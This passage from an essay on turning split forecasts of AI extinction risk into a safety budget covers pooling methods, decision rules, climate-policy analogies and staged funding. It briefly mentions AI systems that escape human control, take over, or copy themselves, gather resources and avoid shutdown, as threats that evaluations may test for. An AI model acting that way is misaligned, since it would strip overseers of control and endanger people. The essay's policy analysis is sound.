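The lottery example does show that equal weights can be foolish. Someone who knows how lotteries work should give the tenth person's estimate almost no weight and then take the weighted mean. The same method works for the safety leaders' 25%. If the units match and the risk falls within ten years, Jones's rule gives a budget of zero until the 25% gets about 8% of the weight, with the rest on 0.38%. At a weight of 10%, the budget is about 2% of GDP a year. A funder who finds the linear pool's answer absurd can therefore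 state how little weight the safety leaders deserve, which is easier to examine than a preference for one kind of average.

### Two forecasts and three budgets

The table below weights superforecasters and safety leaders equally and uses the same version of Jones's rule as before. Averaging the budgets means calculating each group's best budget separately (zero and 25.5%) and taking the midpoint.

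| Method | Pooled risk | Budget, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 12.7% | 18.4 |
| Average of the two budgets | none | 12.8 |
| Geometric pool | 3.4% | 4.2 |

For the United States, the highest and lowest budgets differ by about $4.4 trillion a year, although all three methods use the same two forecasts and the same weights.

The geometric pool gives the smallest budget because it takes the midpoint in ratios. Its 3.4% is about nine times the low forecast and a seventh of the high one. The pool is also very sensitive to the low forecast. If the superforecasters had said 0.0001%, the geometric pool would fall to 0.06% and its budget to zero, while the linear pool's budget would barely move, from 18.4% to 18.2%. The cut to zero makes no sense for a funder who thinks the two accounts are equally likely, because the risk is still 25% under the other account.

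Averaging the budgets gives too low a figure because the best budget rises more slowly at higher levels of risk. Increasing the risk estimate from 0.38% to 12.7%, about halfway to 25%, adds 18.4 points to the budget, while increasing it from 12.7% to 25% adds only another 7.1.

Averaging budgets can also give too large a figure. The two XPT groups' forecasts, 0.38% and 3%, have a linear pool of 1.7%, which is too low to justify any spending under this rule. But the average of their budgets is about 1.4% of GDP, because the superforecasters' budget is zero no matter how far their forecast falls below the threshold.

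In the example with forecasts of 0.38% and 25%, averaging the budgets is a mistake, but it loses little of the benefit. Under the funder's equal weights, spending 12.8% of GDP yields about 93% of the net benefit of spending 18.4%. Spending 4.2%, the budget implied by the geometric pool, yields less than half of that benefit.

All of these budgets depend on the danger arriving within ten years. If each forecast's risk is spread evenly over the period it covers, the linear pool is about 1.9% per decade and the budget is zero.

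### When pessimists also think the problem is harder

So far both groups have agreed that unlimited spending could remove half of the risk. Suppose the safety leaders think it could remove only a tenth, perhaps because they expect some developer to ignore whatever researchers discover. Their own best budget then falls from 25.5% of GDP to 8.3%.

The effect on the combined budget is much larger. What the funder has to average is each group's risk multiplied by its mitigable share:

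½ × (0.38% × 0.5) + ½ × (25% × 0.1) ≈ 1.35%

When each share is one half, this average is 6.35%. The budget drops from 18.4% of GDP to about 1.4%, though neither group changes its forecast.

Averaging the risks and the shares separately would hide most of the drop. The mean risk is 12.69% and the mean share is 0.3. Their product, 3.8%, gives a budget of 12.9%. This method applies some of the superforecasters' optimism about solutions to the safety leaders' much larger risk estimate, a combination that neither group believes.

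If instead the superforecasters think only a tenth of the risk can be removed, the combined budget hardly changes, because their share of the expected benefit was already tiny. So a funder who can ask only one more question should ask the pessimists how much of the risk money could remove.

#### What pessimists say about solutions

Surveys seldom ask both how large the risk is and how much of it people could prevent. The 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk came close, asking about the risk from too little safety research and the risk from AI that doesn't do what people intended. Dividing a person's first answer by their second gives a rough estimate of the share of the risk they thought was preventable. The two medians imply a share of about two-thirds. The table groups the 43 people who gave single figures by their second answer.

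| Risk that AI doesn't do what people intended | People | Median share that research could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 17 | 91% |
| 30% to 50% | 13 | 50% |
| Above 50% | 13 | 98% |

The most pessimistic group was, if anything, the most hopeful about research. This is more notable because the calculation divides by each person's risk estimate, which tends to give a lower share to people with high estimates.

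Individual answers varied widely. One respondent put the risk at 66% and the part due to too little research at 26%. They thought developers might apply a solution badly or not at all, safe systems might lose out to more capable ones, and the problem might have no solution. Another gave 30% and 25%, reasoning that a civilisation willing to pause for a research effort as huge as the survey's hypothetical one would already have removed most of the danger.

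That effort was to last 200 years, so the answers are about what is possible at almost any price. Someone who believes it would solve nearly everything can also believe that the next billion dollars would solve very little.

The 2026 poll of safety leaders gives weaker evidence about what the next billion would achieve. When 58 of them named up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen. Advocacy and policy were near the top. In papers written for the same meeting, participants broadly agreed that a shortage of talent, not money, was holding the field back. This suggests that extra money for research would achieve less than the 2021 answers imply, but not that the leaders consider the problem hopeless. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards devoting more resources to the danger of an AI takeover,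 and people with earlier AGI forecasts tended to give somewhat higher risk estimates.

None of this supports a mitigable share as low as a tenth for pessimists in general. That value is still worth testing because changing this input alone cuts the budget by more than nine-tenths.

### Choosing weights and a rule

A funder can combine the forecasts in five steps.

1. Convert every forecast to the same event and period before pooling.
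2. Set the weights before calculating any budget, using the forecasters' records and the way each group was recruited. Groups that draw on the same people or arguments should share one weight, so that no camp counts twice.
3. Decide what the spread within each group means. If it reflects careless answers, use the median or drop the extremes. If the answers are considered views that could each be right, use the mean.
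4. Multiply each group's risk by its own mitigable share, average the results arithmetically, and apply the spending rule once. Where nobody asked a group about the share, try both a half and a tenth.
5. Repeat the calculation with the geometric pool. If the budget collapses, it rests on the weight given to the highest forecast, and that weight deserves a second look before any money is committed.

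## Choosing a budget while the disagreement lasts

Every budget so far has started from a forecast, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't start there. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasts of extinction from AI are guesses that look like measurements. Some politicians hold a similar view. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes California's governor and members of Congress from California, who opposed a state AI safety bill partly because nobody had yet observed the disasters it was designed to prevent.

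### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that it is illegitimate for a state to limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that an official who acts on a forecast must be able to explain where the number came from. They consider three possible explanations and think none of them works for forecasts of extinction from AI.

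Forecasters of AI risk have to rely on their own judgement. An insurer can use past accidents among similar drivers, and astronomers can use theory to estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from the frequency of small ones. People have proposed comparing AI with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments respond, and nobody has a reliable model of either. In the XPT, the AI expert at the 75th percentile gave 12% for extinction by 2100, at least a hundred times the figure from the superforecaster at the 25th percentile.

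Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't replace an explanation either. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about a hundred million resolved questions to show that the other forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. So many are needed because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. A test with only rare dangers would need far fewer questions, but still more than we have from history.

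They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it. They accept that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set these aside on the grounds that people who want to restrict AI should bear the burden of proof. That rule is fair in a debate about bans, but it works less well for a budget, where an estimate that is too low can also do harm.

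One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their further claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to make things worse.

The reply is even stronger when the decision is about money, because spending nothing is also choosing a budget. Suppose $10 billion spent over ten years would remove 1% of the decade's extinction risk. If we value each American life at $10 million, refusing to spend the money makes sense only if that risk is below about 0.03%. An official who refuses without naming a probability is still acting as if the risk were that low, or as if the programme wouldn't work.

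The argument about freedom also applies much less to spending than to restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast licences for AI models with more funding for defences. They want more money for research on AI's risks, but they reject deriving the amount from a probability of doom, partly because a policy's effects are also uncertain, sometimes including whether it would raise or lower the risk.

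#### Spending that works either way

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "no regret" policies instead of a calculation. These policies help, or at least do no harm, if the pair's main assumptions turn out to be wrong, and they include technical expertise in government, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor also cautiously support the open release of AI models, which they admit might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A funder who believes the safety leaders would leave that item out, so the choice of policies still depends partly on the disputed risk.

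Their newer essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), argues for *resilience*, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They would pay for better screening of orders for synthetic biological material, and for security testing at hospitals, schools and power grids. They expect limits on access to powerful models to gain only a few months, because freely available models are so close behind the best ones.

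Resilience measures are easiest to justify against misuse by people, where sceptics and worried experts disagree least. They do less for someone whose main fear is an AI that escapes human control. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, disputes the idea that "speculative" risks can be treated as a separate category and set aside. If the paper is right, a budget limited to resilience could leave most of the danger in place.

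### Three rules applied to the same choice

Suppose a funder takes seriously two estimates of extinction risk over the coming decade. One is 0.05%, the superforecasters' forecast spread evenly to 2100. The other is 2%, close to the safety leaders' forecast if extinction makes up half of their 25%. The funder can spend nothing, $10 billion or $500 billion over the decade. The shares of risk removed in the table are assumptions for this example, and the net benefit counts American lives at $10 million each.

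| Budget over ten years | Share of risk removed | Net benefit if the risk is 0.05% | Net benefit if the risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| $10 billion | 1% | $7 billion | $670 billion |
| $500 billion | 5% | −$415 billion | $2,900 billion |

*Expected value* is the average of the two results, weighted by how likely the funder thinks each risk level is. With a weight of 10% on the higher level, the two programmes are worth

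$10 billion: 90% × 7 + 10% × 670 ≈ $73 billion

$500 billion: 90% × (−415) + 10% × 2,900 ≈ −$84 billion

The funder should choose the $10 billion programme. The larger one becomes the better choice when the weight on the higher risk passes about 16%.

*Minimax regret* needs no weights. Regret is the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved at the same level of risk. The funder picks the budget whose largest possible regret is smallest. At a risk of 2%, spending nothing has its largest regret, $2.9 trillion, and so does spending $10 billion, at $2.2 trillion. The largest regret from spending $500 billion is $422 billion, which occurs if the risk is 0.05%. The funder therefore chooses the $500 billion programme.

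This approach avoids an argument about how to weight the forecasts, but not about which ones to include. If the higher level is the XPT experts' 0.39% instead of 2%, the largest regret from the $10 billion programme falls to about $40 billion, and that programme becomes the choice. The choice changes when the higher level is about 0.67%. Someone can therefore change the answer by adding a high enough forecast, however little anyone believes it.

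*Ambiguity aversion* is a dislike of unknown odds beyond the dislike of risk itself. A funder can include it simply by giving the worse account more weight than its best guess would. If the funder doubles the weight on the 2% risk from 10% to 20%, the $500 billion programme comes out ahead, at $248 billion against $140 billion for the smaller one. This assumes that the worse account is the one in which more people die. An official who mainly fears being blamed for waste would add weight to the 0.05% account instead and keep the smaller programme.

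All three rules favour spending something, because the $10 billion programme is worth its cost at both levels of risk. If the funder gives the higher level a weight above 16%, all three favour the $500 billion programme. They disagree only when the funder considers the higher level unlikely but can't dismiss it. The agreement on spending something depends on the $10 billion programme removing at least about 0.6% of the risk. If it removed less, it would cost more than it was worth at the lower level, and a funder who was almost sure of that level could reasonably spend nothing.

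#### Separating evidence from ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts say how much of their forecast rests on evidence. He splits an opinion into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first part divided by the sum of the first two.

A forecast of 25% could therefore come from someone with 25% certainty of catastrophe, 75% certainty of safety and no ignorance. It could also come from someone with 0.1% certainty of catastrophe, 0.3% certainty of safety and 99.6% ignorance. Lohn calls the certainty of catastrophe *Belief*. *Plausibility* is 100% minus the certainty of safety, so it is 25% for the first person and 99.7% for the second.

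An expected-value calculation gives the same result for these two people, but a funder who dislikes ambiguity might treat them differently. Lohn thinks high Plausibility could justify stronger action. The second person should change their forecast much more readily in response to new evidence, which makes research into the size of the risk more valuable.

The method isn't ready to set a budget. Lohn combines two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty of safety, it is about 4% under one standard rule and 3% under another. He admits that such rules can give strange results, and he knows of no one who has applied them to AI risk. But policymakers could easily ask his two extra questions, which are how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against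 one.

### How climate policy handled split experts

Climate economists faced a similar problem with the *social cost of carbon*, the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The models behind the official US figure, then about $40 a tonne, gave little information about extreme outcomes. So for *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, Pindyck (2018) surveyed people who had published highly cited work on climate change.

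He asked them how likely it was that climate change would make the world economy at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% smaller in 50 years than it would otherwise be. He also asked how much emissions growth would have to fall to prevent a loss of 20% or more. He then divided the value of preventing such losses by the total cut in emissions to get a cost per tonne. He contacted 6,833 people. About 1,000 replied, but only about 9% of those contacted gave usable answers.

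The average was $174 a tonne among economists and $316 among climate scientists, but the gap depends on how the answers are combined. When Pindyck fitted a single curve to each group's answers, the economists' figure ranged from $149 to $348 depending on the type of curve, and the climate scientists' from $200 to $270. The economists' figure was higher than the climate scientists' with the curve that gave extreme losses the most weight.

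Pindyck refused to name one correct value. He suggested about $80 for readers who drop extreme answers and trust economists and confident respondents more, and about $200 for readers who treat all respondents equally. Both were well above the official figure of $40, so the experts' disagreement didn't affect whether to raise it. A later review, *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, also supports raising the official figure. It reweighted twenty years of published estimates to allow for omissions that experts had identified, which more than doubled the resulting figure, to $283.

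For AI, the choice of forecast affects whether to spend anything, as well as how much. On Jones's curve, a low forecast supports no spending and a high one supports hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Publishing both results, as Pindyck did, would be honest, but someone would still have to choose between them.

#### What official guidance requires

American agencies assess new regulations under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB replaced the 2003 version in 2023 but restored it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. OMB (2003) listed formal probability analysis for billion-dollar rules among the main features of that version. When scientists are too divided for such an analysis, the circular lets agencies present several scenarios without saying how likely each one is.

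Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) criticises the 2003 circular as vague on these cases. An agency could follow the circular by printing the superforecasters' budget next to the safety leaders' budget, but the circular has no rule for choosing between them. It covers regulations, not spending programmes, although the difficulty is the same for both.

The UK Treasury's Green Book recommends calculating a *switching value*, the level at which an uncertain input would reverse the decision. It is closely related to break-even effectiveness but is useful here because it can be stated as a probability. Compared with spending nothing, the $10 billion programme in the table has a switching value of about 0.03% extinction risk over the decade, and the $500 billion programme about 0.3%. The superforecasters' 0.05% exceeds only the first value, while the XPT experts'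 0.39% exceeds both. A minister deciding on the larger programme then has to judge only whether the risk is above 0.3%, which is easier than defending an exact forecast.

### A decision that barely depends on the risk

The forecast heavily affects the size of a safety budget but may not affect the best way to fund it. Gan asks where an AI company should find extra computing power for safety research. In his starting case, the company uses 50% of its computing power to make its AI more capable, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety.

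Taking computing power from customers means they get less service now. Taking it from capability research delays better models and the day when the company finishes that research and can give the freed computers to customers. Which loss is smaller depends on the share of computing power customers would receive after that day. In Gan's main case, taking it from customers causes the smaller loss if that share would be above 63.5%. Below that, some of the extra safety computing should come from capability research.

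This threshold is the same whether the starting probability of catastrophe is 25% or 75%. The benefit isn't, since the extra safety work cuts the first probability to 14% and the second to 51%. Gan measures danger by the *cumulative hazard*, H, from which the probability follows:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

The safety work cuts H by nearly half in both cases, from 0.29 to 0.15 in the first and from 1.39 to 0.71 in the second. Raising the overall danger increases the value of safety computing from both sources by about the same proportion, so it doesn't change which source is cheaper.

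Other inputs do change which source is cheaper. If the regulator lets customers lose three times as much service, capability research becomes the cheaper source no matter how much computing power customers would later receive. Research is also cheaper once it uses more than about 64% of the company's computing power, even if customers could use all the freed computing power. Gan cites one leading company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of computing expenditure went to something other than serving paying customers. A regulator could therefore learn more about where to take computing power from by reading company accounts than by running another survey on catastrophe risk. It would still need a view of the risk to decide how much service customers should give up.

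### Paying in stages

A funder can revise a ten-year budget partway through. Starting with the $10 billion programme leaves the option of expanding later, and a *value of information* calculation estimates what that option might be worth.

Suppose the funder again gives the 2% risk a weight of 10%. Someone who knew the true risk in advance would choose $10 billion at the lower level and $500 billion at the higher one, for an expected benefit of

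90% × 7 + 10% × 2,900 ≈ $296 billion

The best choice is worth $73 billion if the funder doesn't know which group is right. Finding out before committing to a budget would be worth up to about $223 billion, more than a hundred times what donors now spend on AI safety in a year.

Research can provide only a partial answer, but that can still be valuable. Suppose a test of AI systems has a 40% chance of an alarming result if the high forecast is right and a 10% chance if the low one is. An alarming result would raise the funder's weight on the high forecast from 10% to 31%, enough to justify the $500 billion programme. A reassuring result would lower the weight to 7% and leave the funder's decision unchanged. The test would be worth about $51 billion if the result came immediately. If it came after four of the ten years, and costs and benefits were spread evenly, the test would be worth about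 $31 billion.

Real tests may be less informative. Even the best question from the 2023 project would barely have narrowed one pair's disagreement.

#### What will be known by 2030

The pace of AI progress up to 2030 will help a funder choose between the forecasts, because the 2026 expert panel thought a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. By the end of 2030, the funder will know which scenario is closer to the truth and can move the budget towards the matching forecast. Testers may also have established whether AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Reaching 2030 without a catastrophe will do little to settle the disagreement.

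The Delphi study's forecasts of harm can be checked in 2030. Its experts gave each of 18 kinds of risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then without further measures. If they were right on average, at least 1.8 of the 18 should do so, although one disaster could count under several kinds of risk. If none has by then, a funder would have some reason to discount similar warnings. But the study's threshold for a catastrophe was so low that even several would be weak evidence about extinction.

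#### When waiting costs too much

Whether it is worth waiting for these results depends on how much weight the funder already gives the high forecast. If the costs and benefits in the table arrive evenly over ten years, a funder who gives the 2% risk a weight of 10% gains about $16 billion a year in expectation by keeping the small programme while waiting. At a weight of 50%, waiting costs about $90 billion a year in expectation.

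Waiting does much more harm if the danger comes early. If AGI arrives in 2033, the safety leaders' median date, a programme that expanded after the 2030 results would have perhaps two or three years to achieve anything. If the whole 2% risk fell before 2031, the expansion would come too late. Gan's model also supports early spending, because safety knowledge gained at the start reduces every later hazard. He finds that little is lost by fixing the shares of computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable.

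Some of the money also has to be spent early because, as *Radical Optionality* warns, the institutions needed to govern transformative AI will take years to build, and governments are tempted to delay when they are uncertain. A government that spends nothing until 2030 would have few people able to run a $500 billion programme in 2031, or to judge whether the test results justified one. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat gathering evidence as a goal in its own right, so people who disagree about the danger could support the same first stage of funding for testing, incident reporting and technical staff.

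The funder should decide in advance which results would expand the programme and which would shrink it. Otherwise each side can explain away inconvenient results. Expansion shouldn't require a disaster, because a funder who takes the high forecast seriously is paying to prevent the first one.
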